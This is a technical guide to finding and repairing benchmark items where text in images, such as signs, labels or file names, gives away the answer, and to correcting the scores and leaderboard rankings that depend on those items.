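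A model that operates a computer receives screenshots of whatever is open. These can show a folder name, a browser tab title, an earlier search or a document with the answers. A file called "Shoreline_01.jpg" reveals the location even if the evaluator has masked every sign in the photograph.

The evaluator can't screen all the screenshots in advance, because each one depends on what the model did before. A clean user account with neutral file names removes many of the clues, and running OCR on the saved screenshots afterward can find others. The button labels and menus that the model needs to use the computer are part of the task and should stay.

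### Refusals and questions about identity

Many safety tests measure how often a model declines a request that includes a picture. *VLSBench* (2024) describes a fault in which the typed question gives away what is dangerous about the picture, which is the reverse of a text leak. In one example from an earlier benchmark, both the picture and the question show that the location is a prison. A model can decline such a request based on the question alone, so a refusal doesn't show that it understood the picture. A no-image control will find these items, and an evaluator should run it when a model first accepts images.

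Text in the picture causes a different problem. A refusal rate can change because the model reads better, even if it applies the same rule as before. Suppose a model can read the relevant text in a share *r* of the items, declines a share *a* of those, and declines a share *b* of the rest. Then

refusal rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

In a hypothetical test, a warning label in the picture is the only sign that the model should decline. The model declines 90% of the requests when it can read the label and none when it can't. If it reads half of the labels, its refusal rate is 45%. If the next version reads 90% of them, the rate rises to 81%. The new version looks much more cautious, even though it still declines 90% of the requests whose labels it can read.

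Better reading can also lower the refusal rate. Suppose a test asks who is in each of 200 portraits, and every portrait shows a name badge. The model doesn't name people from their faces, but when it can read a badge, it gives the name 95% of the time. The old version reads 40 badges, so it gives 38 names and declines 162 times (81%). The new version reads 160 badges, so it gives 152 names and declines 48 times (24%). Someone who sees only the two rates might conclude that the model has become willing to recognise faces.

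The evaluator can separate these explanations with two extra runs, one that measures how well the model reads similar badges in pictures without people, and one that repeats the identity test with the badges covered. If the refusal rate with covered badges stays the same, better reading is the likely cause of the change. If it falls, the model may have become more willing to identify people from their appearance.

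The correct response depends on what the developer intends. Evaluators can look for this in the *system card*, a document that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. They should check whether the card for that version distinguishes between repeating a visible name and recognising a face. Captions need extra care because the name may belong to the photographer or to someone outside the picture.

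### A short routine for a new version

1. Record the inputs of both versions, including image size, number of frames, subtitles, audio and tools. A provider may change these without changing the model's name.
2. Have the new version transcribe the images without seeing the questions. Send any text that the old screen missed for review.
3. Choose the items to run again. Include those with known leaks, those with text that used to be too small to read, and a random sample of the rest.
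4. Run both versions on the original and masked items with their normal inputs. Then run the new version with the new input or tool switched off, if possible.
5. Compare the gains. Suppose the old version scores 60% on the original items and 52% on the masked ones, and the new version scores 72% and 56%. The new version gains 12 points on the original items but only 4 on the masked ones, so about 8 points of its gain depend on the text. The control with other areas masked shows whether damage to the pictures explains part of this.
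6. For safety items, report how often the model could read the relevant text alongside the refusal rate.
7. Save the results with the exact model version and settings, so that the next check has something to compare with.

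## Repairing or replacing the affected items

An evaluator who has confirmed a text leak can edit the image, rewrite the question, find another image or drop the item. It makes sense to try the smallest change first, because any change can alter what the item tests. Wang and colleagues accept a repair only if it targets the suspected clue, preserves the medical question and its correct answer, leaves one best option and keeps the original alongside the edited version. These conditions also suit subjects other than medicine.

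### Cropping and masking

Cropping works well for text near an edge, such as the place and date that a dashboard camera prints along the bottom of a frame. It takes almost no effort and doesn't alter the remaining pixels. But it can remove evidence or change the answer, for example by cutting off a car when the question asks how many there are. It can also make an item easier. Wang and colleagues warn about medical images cropped so tightly around an abnormality that the framing shows where it is.

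Cropping an image can make previously illegible text readable, because a system that shrinks every image to the same width shrinks a cropped photograph less than the whole one. The cropped image therefore needs to be screened for text again.

Masking is nearly as easy and works anywhere in the image, but the mask can be a clue to what it covers. If only photographs with place names have masks in a permanent benchmark, a model trained on similar items could learn that a masked photograph usually shows a town. Adding masks of similar size to some photographs without leaks weakens that connection.

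On a diagram or scan, a neutral label is often better than a mask. Replacing "Left fallopian tube" with "A" hides the name but still shows which structure the label marks. Wang and colleagues deleted that label from the item about the 14-year-old girl with abdominal pain. One automatic check found that the leak was gone, but another flagged the edit for also removing the arrows that helped locate the anatomy. If a model did worse on the edited image, the missing arrows could be the reason.

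### Painting out the text

An image-editing model can replace text with a plausible background. This suits signs on plain walls and labels on simple backgrounds, where covering the text would be conspicuous. The evaluator usually has to mark the area to fill with a mask, whose shape affects the result. Nakada and Kubota (2025), in *What Shape Is Optimal for Masks in Text Removal?*, studied this on 95 images, mostly of documents with dense text. Masking each character separately worked best, with masks looser than the tightest possible fit. A mask that is too wide removes background that the model needs, while one that follows every stroke may be unlike the masks in the model's training data. Street photographs may need different settings, so it is worth trying several mask sizes on a small sample.

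The editor can also change more than the text. The SIGNPOST-Bench pipeline of Li, Liu and colleagues resized images to about one megapixel before editing them. An evaluator who does this should resize the originals the same way, because a difference in scores could otherwise come from the resolution instead of the words.

Video is harder to repair because the filled area has to match from frame to frame. In *SEDiT*, Hui and Bai (2026) list artefacts, blurring and flicker among the faults of existing tools, which also have trouble outlining transparent or decorative subtitles. Their system removes subtitles without a mask and lets the user protect an area, such as a logo. An evaluator could use this to keep a scoreboard needed to answer the question. But the system applies the protection to a compressed version of the video and then reconstructs the frames, so the protected area may differ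 slightly from the original.

### The MedQA-MM image edits

Wang and colleagues removed arrows, highlights and similar marks from medical images, and their experiment shows how much work a careful repair takes. They did not remove words, and they instructed the model that located the marks to leave panel letters, scan labels and measurements alone.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| First screen found a possible added mark | 2,605 |
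| Stricter check confirmed a manual annotation | 1,088 |
| Mark pointed to the relevant finding and the task didn't need it | 856 |
| Sampled for editing | 370 |
| Edited version passed the checks | 200 |

Each edit had four steps:

1. *Locating*: a model recorded the position of each mark. For a circle, it had to select the drawn line and leave out the finding inside.
2. *Editing*: an image editor received a crop around the mark and a transparent mask showing which pixels it could change. It produced five versions from five prompts, which emphasised different aims, such as removing faint edges or matching the surrounding texture.
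3. *Compositing*: the researchers pasted the result back into the original image, but only inside the mask.
4. *Judging*: a model compared the original crop, the mask and the repaired crop to decide whether the edit was usable. Failed cases could get another attempt, with the reason for the failure in the prompt.

Only 54% of the sampled cases produced a usable pair, even with five versions of each edit and further attempts. Medical experts judged 45 of the 46 edits they reviewed valid, but the sample is small, so up to about 12% of all 200 edits could still raise a concern.

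Each model then answered both versions of every item ten times. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.75 points, or between seven and eight items per run, the largest loss among the eight models with individual results. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55 points and Qwen3.5-0.8B lost 3.20, while GPT-5.4 and MedGemma-27B lost almost nothing. Because GPT-5.4 and its smaller version differed so much, an evaluator can't assume that one model's result applies to the rest of its family.

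Wang and colleagues also counted how often a model used the mark in its explanation and its answer changed from right to wrong without the mark. For GPT-5.4, this happened in 5.6% of the cases where its explanation used the mark, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. The count leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right, so some of these cases probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. The change in accuracy is better evidence because it includes changes in both directions.

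The experiment has no control in which the editor repaired a similar unmarked area, so the editing itself could have caused some of the loss. The experiment also can't show how much words inflate medical scores. That would require a similar comparison on the few items with repairable text leaks.

### Rewriting the question or the options

If the text can't be removed from an image, the evaluator can rewrite the question or its answer options. When a scan labels several structures, the other labelled structures can serve as the wrong options, so that reading the labels doesn't reveal the answer. The evaluator can also ask about something the text doesn't give away, but this may also change the skill the item tests. Asking which way the car is travelling would remove the leak from the Shoreline photograph, but the item would no longer test recognition of the place.

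Repairing an item mainly takes subject expertise, since a small change in wording can make a second option correct. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite answer options to remove clues in their wording, and experts reviewed 150 of the results. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. The rewriting fully dealt with the clue in only 91 items, partly in 57 and not at all in two.

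A rewrite can also introduce a new clue. In the 306 items whose correct option had been the longest, the edits made at least one wrong option even longer. Models then chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. At least part of the 6.6-point fall in accuracy may therefore come from a new bias towards the longest option, which was now wrong. Making the options similar in length would be a fairer repair. An image that names only one wrong option could also mislead models, so it is better if the image names several.

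*DatBench* (2026) proposes transforming and filtering existing benchmarks instead of constantly building new ones, and recommends turning multiple-choice questions into open ones where possible. This helps when the text in an image only narrows the options. For example, a model that sees a sign in Latvian can pick Riga from four cities if the other three are in different countries, but an open question still requires it to name the city. An open question doesn't help if the sign says "Riga". Where open questions aren't practical, *DatBench* uses circular evaluation, which repeats the question with the options in different positions. This makes lucky guesses less likely to count, but a model that can read the answer in the image will still get it right every time.

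### Finding a new image

A new image is the best choice when the text covers important evidence or when editing would look artificial. For charts, the evaluator can often redraw the same data without the printed values, as Islam and colleagues did. For street scenes, turning the camera may be enough. Li, Liu and colleagues split each Baidu panorama into four views and kept the one with the most valid text. An evaluator could instead keep the view with the least text, which would leave the location and the correct answer unchanged.

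In other cases, a new image takes more work. Someone has to find it, obtain the rights, confirm the answer and screen it for new leaks. The new image may also be easier or harder than the old one, so the difference between scores on the two doesn't measure the effect of the text.

The larger risk is that replacements skew the benchmark towards scenes without text. Replacing shopping streets with empty roads would remove many signs, but also much of the architecture and street furniture that people use to recognise towns. The evaluator should choose replacements from the same country and type of place as the originals. If there aren't enough, editing some of the originals is better than filling the benchmark with countryside.

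The size of this problem depends on the source of the images. In the two collections of web photographs behind SIGNPOST-Bench, about 23% passed the first text screen, which for these collections used only an English recogniser. Suitable replacements should be fairly easy to find in such collections but much harder among photographs of city centres.

### Dropping items or reporting them separately

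Dropping an item is sensible when no safe repair exists. Wang and colleagues dropped nine items in which an implant or other treatment material revealed too much, because removing a metal rod from an X-ray would change the medical evidence. Dropping items takes little immediate effort, but dropping many can change the benchmark's content.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* describes how researchers removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about space and layout in videos. They wanted to reduce the number of questions that a model could answer from patterns in the wording and answers. This removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. They released the remaining 2,362 questions as a separate benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, because the new scores were not comparable with the original ones.

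They also compared their targeted removal of questions with random removal, a check that is useful for text leaks too. One fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the video rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points after the targeted removal, but stayed at 12.4 on average after random removal of the same share. The increase therefore depended on which questions they removed, not just how many.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter rule called B-Clean, which drops every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. An evaluator could adapt it to text leaks by giving the models only the transcript. The rule treats all models in a comparison equally, but adding a model can change the set of questions, and the evaluator then has to recalculate all the scores.

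Keeping the leaking items in a separate group avoids losing them. This suits items whose text also appears in real use and items on which reviewers disagree. Each group's score is less precise than the combined score because the group has fewer items. If a model scores 70% on a group of 65 items, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. The separation doesn't help if people quote only the combined score, so the group labels should stay in the data file and in any published table.

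### The 1,000-item subset

After filtering and repairing, Wang and colleagues assembled a 1,000-item benchmark, also called MedQA-MM. The items make up 22.6% of the 4,432 candidates from MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the health and medicine part of MMMU. The selection also favoured difficult items that seemed to depend on the image. The table compares average accuracy (%) on this benchmark with the results on the full audit. The two columns may not cover the same models, so the pattern within each column is more informative than the difference between them.

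| Input | 7,706 audited items | 1,000-item subset |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 | 26.59 |
| Image and options | 43.84 | 28.47 |
| Question and options | 53.96 | 5.21 |
| Options only | 29.71 | 12.33 |

The subset largely achieves its main aim, since the tested models scored only 5.21% without the image. But that is far below the 20–26% or so that random guessing would give on the three sources, probably because the filter kept items that these or similar models got wrong without the image. A model that played no part in the filtering would probably score higher. Even with the full input, the tested models did little better than guessing.

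Models also scored 1.88 points higher without the question. The selection may explain this too. On the full audit, adding the question to the options raised accuracy by 24 points, but on the subset it lowered accuracy by 7. Filtering out items with helpful question text leaves a higher share of items with misleading question text. If some of these questions still mislead a model that has the image, withholding them can raise its score.

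Wang and colleagues looked for other causes in a sample of 300 wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 32 of them as cases where the model had followed the question text despite decisive evidence in the image, and experts agreed with 92 of the 100 classifications they checked. In a separate sample of 70 errors, experts attributed 15 mainly to misreading the image, 21 to faulty reasoning and 29 to problems with the item or its data. The last figure is worrying because removing the items that models get right also raises the share of items whose reference answers are wrong or ambiguous. Experts should therefore check the reference answers that remain, and the evaluator should test the reduced set on some models that weren't used to select the items.

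The subset is therefore a difficult test with fewer shortcuts, as Wang and colleagues describe it, rather than a corrected version of the original benchmarks. It also doesn't isolate the effect of in-image text, because most of the filtering addressed other faults.

### Why changing the model is a poor repair

An evaluator could leave the images unchanged and tell the model to ignore any writing in them. With an open model, the evaluator could also switch off the attention heads that carry information about text, as Dyslexify does. Either method can be useful in deployment, where the aim is to make a system safer. For example, a company may accept an object-identification system that reads text somewhat less well if misleading labels then cause fewer errors.

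Adding a warning prompt or switching off attention heads changes the system being tested. The score then describes the modified model, which may also be worse at reading text that the task needs. Warning prompts have had inconsistent effects, and only the developer can switch off heads in most commercial models. Switching them off only in the models that allow it would make comparisons between models unfair.

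Instructing models to ignore text in the images can also reverse a ranking, because some models follow the instruction more often than others. Suppose 40 of 100 items leak their answers, and two models can each solve half of the leaking items and half of the clean ones by visual skill. Both read the answer from every leaking item unless they follow the instruction. The first model follows it on 90% of the leaking items and scores 30 + 40 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 52, where 30 is its score on the clean items. The second follows it on 40% and scores 30 + 40 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 62. The second model leads by 10 points only because it follows the instruction less often.

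Wang and colleagues add that changing the model can't settle whether a clue belongs in an item. Someone still has to decide that for each item. An arrow on a scan may be helpful when a doctor has already marked the area of interest, but it invalidates a test of whether the model can find that area unaided. If the deployed product will always include an instruction to ignore text, though, the evaluation should include it too, and the report should state that the system was tested with that instruction.

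### What to document for each item

Wang and colleagues recommend recording each item's origin, the information the model received, the suspected clues, the repairs, the checks and any remaining risk. SIGNPOST-Bench adds details needed to reproduce an edit, such as the original text, its position, the replacement and the editor's settings. The table shows an example record for the Shoreline photograph, in which the identifier, repair and checks are invented.

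| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | Street-0417, version 2, linked to version 1 |
| Source and rights | Source identifier, licence and permission to publish edits |
| Target skill | Recognising a place by its appearance |
| Input to the model | Pixels, question and prompt, without the file name or metadata |
| In-image text | "Shoreline", "Northgate Way" and other signs, with their positions |
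| Decision | Remove, because the text names the city or suggests its location |
| Repair | Painted out, with the editor's version, mask, prompt and random seed |
| Checks | No readable text in a new transcript; two reviewers confirmed the answer |
| Evidence of an effect | Models' answers to the original and edited versions |
| Remaining risk | The shape of the signs still suggests an American motorway |

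The record should also include who or what made each check, because a model's approval of an edit is weaker evidence than a specialist's. It should include the reason for keeping any relevant text in items left unchanged. It should also list each dropped item's category and the reason for dropping it, so that others can see whether the cuts skewed the benchmark.

Copyright may prevent the evaluator from publishing the images. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore released source identifiers and instructions for rebuilding their edited images. But they had to remove records of expired images while building the benchmark, so some of the remaining identifiers may stop working too. A checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of a file, lets others confirm that a rebuilt image is identical to the one in the original test.

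## Correcting the score and the comparisons built on it

An evaluator who has repaired the leaking items can work out how much they raised the published score. Suppose that a share *ℓ* of a benchmark's items leak. A model gets a share *p* of these right with the text and a share *q* without it, and it gets a share *c* of the other items right. Then

original score = *ℓ* × *p* + (1 − *ℓ*) × *c*

repaired score = *ℓ* × *q* + (1 − *ℓ*) × *c*.

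The items without leaks add the same amount to both scores, so subtracting the second from the first gives

score inflation = *ℓ* × (*p* − *q*).

For example, suppose that 80 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leak. A new model gets 95% of them right with the text and 55% without it, so the leaks add 0.08 × 40 = 3.2 points to its score. An older model has the same skill on these items but reads poorly. It gets 60% with the text and 55% without it, so the leaks add only 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points. If the published scores are 76% and 70%, 2.8 points of the new model's 6-point lead come from reading.

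| | Older model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 70.0 | 76.0 | 6.0 |
| Score inflation | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Repaired score | 69.6 | 72.8 | 3.2 |

If the edit also damages the picture, *p* should come from the run with other areas masked, as in the masking test.

If the evaluator drops the 80 items instead of repairing them, the models score 70.9% and 74.3% on the remaining 920, a gap of about 3.5 points. Both corrections are reasonable, but they measure performance on different sets of items and give different results, so the evaluator should state which one they used.

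### An interval for the correction

The paired method from the masking test also gives an interval for score inflation. In the example, the new model gets 76 of the 80 leaking items right with the text and 44 without it. Suppose it gets *b* = 34 of them right only with the text and *c* = 2 right only without it. If *L* is the number of leaking items and *N* is the total number of items, the standard error is

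√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*L*) / *N* = √(36 − 1,024/80) / 1,000 = 0.48 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the new model's inflation is therefore about 2.3 to 4.1 points. If the older model gets 10 items right only with the text and 6 only without it, its interval is −0.4 to 1.2 points, so its inflation could be zero. The two models' inflation differs by 2.8 points, with an interval of about 1.6 to 4.0 if we treat their results as independent. A bootstrap that samples items and keeps both models' answers to each item together would be more accurate.

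These intervals are narrow because the other 920 items are identical in both versions. The evaluator can reuse the stored answers to those items, since a second run would only add random variation. But it is best to run both versions of the 80 leaking items at the same time, in case the provider has changed the model since the first test.

The remaining gain of 3.2 points needs its own confidence interval, based on all 1,000 items. If the two models' results were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, so the new model might not be better.

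### Using the share of leaks as a limit

The formula gives an upper limit on score inflation even before anyone repairs the items that leak. Accuracy on those items can't fall by more than 100 points, so the inflation can't exceed their share of the test.

Wang and colleagues audited 7,706 medical items. For that set, the limit is about 0.8 points, whether the evaluator uses the 65 high-risk items from their text audit or the 60 from their comparison with the options.

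The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can get some of these items right without the text. The open models averaged 54% on the full audit without any images. If they also scored 54% on the 60 items with the text removed, the leaks could add at most 0.4 points.

The limit covers only leaks that the screen found, so it would double if the screen had missed half of all leaks. It also applies to all six question sets combined. If all 60 items came from the smallest set, AMBOSS, which has 646 items, its limit would be about 9 points.

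On the street photographs in IMAGEO-Bench, masking the text lowered the city accuracy of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 20 points, at least 25 times the limit for the medical items.

The limit can also show which comparisons are safe. If one model leads another by 5 points and 0.8% of the items leak, repairing them can't reverse the order. If 8% leak, it might, so the evaluator needs to run both models on the repaired items.

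### When the ranking changes

Two models swap ranks if the leader's inflation exceeds the other model's by more than the published lead. This happened with four pairs among the 20 models that Li, Liu and colleagues tested on SIGNPOST-Bench, and also in the IMAGEO-Bench masking test. The table shows the four pairs' localisation scores on the original photographs and on the versions with the selected text removed.

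| Model | Original | Text removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.16 | 45.56 | 12.60 |
| GPT-5 | 55.73 | 45.67 | 10.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.78 | 34.52 | 8.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 40.66 | 35.61 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.25 | 32.02 | 8.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.88 | 34.22 | 4.66 |
| Grok 4 | 38.15 | 27.10 | 11.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.37 | 28.42 | 6.95 |

Grok 4 led GPT-4o mini by 2.8 points on the original photographs but trailed by 1.3 once the text was removed, because its score fell by 4.1 points more. The localisation score measures distance rather than accuracy, but the formula works for any average of item scores. Every scene in this benchmark had text, so *ℓ* is 1, and for a test of visual recognition the inflation equals the loss.

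The order hardly changed. Only 4 of the 190 pairs reversed, the top four models kept their places, and the rank correlation between the two columns for all 20 models is 0.99. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because each model answered each image only once and the scores have no published intervals. GPT-5's lead of 0.11 points without the text is effectively a tie.

Yuan and colleagues found similar stability when they filtered benchmarks for other faults to create MMGist. They compared 27 models on the original 23,250 items and the 7,262 that remained. The average score fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation was 0.98, and 21 models moved by at most one place. The fall doesn't measure score inflation, because the filtering removed items that nearly every model answered correctly, which lowers the average even if those items have no fault.

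Even when the correlation is high, the order of similar models can change, which matters to someone choosing between them. Before the filtering, GPT-5 scored 70.0, ahead of three models at 69.6. Afterward it scored 49.8 and trailed all three, one of them by 4.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places. Filtered scores ranged from 24 to 65, and most pairs of models were too far apart to change places, so a correlation near 1 is unsurprising.

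*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes BenchMarker, an analysis of twelve benchmarks in which removing badly written questions changed rankings more than removing random ones did. The remaining questions may have differed in content and difficulty, so the paper recommends repairing items in pairs and rerunning all the models.

### Two scores for the same diagrams

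AI2D, the set of school-science diagrams, shows how much a comparison can depend on visible text. Developers often report two scores for it, one with the text in the diagrams masked and one with it visible. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) gave both "for a fair comparison", and *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) did the same. The scores in the table come from *InternVL3.5* (2025), which lists both for dozens of models.

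| Model | With mask | Without mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-VL-8B | 85.8 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 94.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.2 | 94.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1 | 94.4 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.6 | 88.1 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored within half a point of each other without the mask, but with it they were up to 5.5 points apart and in a different order. Keye-VL-8B, a small open model, rose from fourth of the five models without the mask to first with it.

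Some of the difference may not be score inflation, because some questions may need the masked text. The test settings may also have differed, since some of the scores come from other papers and a public leaderboard. But reporting both scores lets readers see that the choice of image matters, which they couldn't see from a single AI2D score.

### What to publish

A corrected report should give each model's original and repaired scores, the number of leaking items, and an interval for the difference between the scores, calculated from matched pairs. It should also list the items whose results changed, so others can check whether a few of them caused most of the correction.

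The models need to run again if the repair changes the input, but not if it changes only the marking. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks about applying written rules, makes the same distinction.

| Repair | Can the evaluator use stored answers? |
|---|---|
| Correcting the answer key or the marking rule | Yes |
| Dropping a leaking item | Yes, with results for each item |
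| Editing the image, question or options | No, every model has to answer the new version |

Even rescoring stored answers can go wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines τ²-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. An announced fix to the benchmark's marking program reversed the order of 4 of 136 pairs of submissions and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In a separate case, the program misidentified the type of four old files, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program still printed a result and reported no error.

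Liu recommends recording the marking program's version and publishing every difference between the old and new results. It is also sensible to mark the old answers under the old rules first. If this doesn't reproduce the published score, the evaluator needs to find out why before correcting anything.

The repaired benchmark needs a new version number or name. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025) corrected an existing set of Japanese questions with images and called the result JMMMU-verified-2025-12 to avoid confusion with the original. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a security benchmark, has a stricter policy that requires its maintainers to keep the original version unchanged, put any correction in a new release, and name the release and test procedure with every result.

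The release history of *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, shows one way to record corrections so that readers can tell which scores are comparable. For version 1.2, the team changed the format of nine items and reran all 25 models on them. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 only added models, so their scores remained comparable with those from 1.2. For version 1.4.1, the team corrected one answer key and re-marked the stored replies without rerunning any model.

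### A correction by a benchmark's own authors

No benchmark team appears to have published a full correction of this kind for text leaks, but *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) is a good example for other faults. It corrects WorkBench, which Styles and Miller created with colleagues in 2024 and which has 690 office tasks for AI agents, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Some of the benchmark's answers were wrong, and some instructions did not match what the marking required. In ten tasks, an agent that copied an email exactly as shown would fail because of how the prompt displayed line breaks.

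Styles and Miller measured the effect of the corrections by testing GPT-4 in the same way on both versions. Its score rose from 49% to 57% on the corrected version, so these faults had lowered the score, whereas text leaks raise it. The corrections changed the wording or the correct answer of 56 tasks (8%). They affected about 14% of tasks when changes to the tools and marking are included.

The 8-point gain is about 55 tasks. If only the 56 reworded or re-keyed tasks had affected the score, GPT-4 would have had to go from wrong to right on almost all of them. The other changes therefore probably contributed too, unless much of the gain was random variation.

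GPT-4's published score from 2024 was 43%, but it scored 49% when the uncorrected tasks were run again later. The corrected score of 57% is 14 points above the published one, and the corrections explain only 8 of those points. The other 6 must come from differences between the original test and the later one, so the uncorrected and corrected tasks need to be run under the same conditions. Styles and Miller advise against comparing scores from 2024 and 2026 directly, and ran 24 models on the corrected tasks to provide a new set of results.

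### When an old model can no longer be run

Providers withdraw old models, so an evaluator may be unable to test one on repaired images. If the old model's result on each item was saved, the evaluator can still drop the leaking items and compare all the models, old and new, on the rest. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* that evaluation programs already save these results, but leaderboards keep only a single score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI2D_TEST* page is an exception, with item-level results for 254 models on 3,088 questions.

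Dropping many items can leave too little of the original test. For example, the B-Clean rule of Asadi and colleagues left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

Text leaks are harder to correct than marking errors in one respect, because you can't tell from stored answers what a model would have said if someone had covered a sign in the image. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes 4,320 old test runs of AI agents that couldn't be regenerated. The researchers could still replay the agents' recorded actions on a clean database and mark the outcomes again. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the correction differed between agents.

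If only the old model's total score is available, the evaluator can calculate a range for its repaired score. In the example with 80 leaking items, the old model scored 70%. If the text never lowered its accuracy, its repaired score must be between 62% and 70%. The new model's repaired score is 72.8%, so the true gain on this set is between 2.8 and 10.8 points, before allowing for chance.

Subtracting a correction measured on another model would give a more precise figure but a less reliable one, because inflation can vary widely between models. On AI2D, the difference between the two scores ranged from 2.7 to 17.5 points for the five models in the table.

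If the range is too wide to be useful, the old score can stay on the leaderboard with a warning. The maintainers of HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, did this after Liu showed that about half of one agent's attempts at an airline task were never marked but counted as failures. They left the scores unchanged but labelled them as lower bounds that aren't directly comparable with another agent's. A score with text leaks would instead be labelled an upper bound, provided the text didn't mislead the model on other items.
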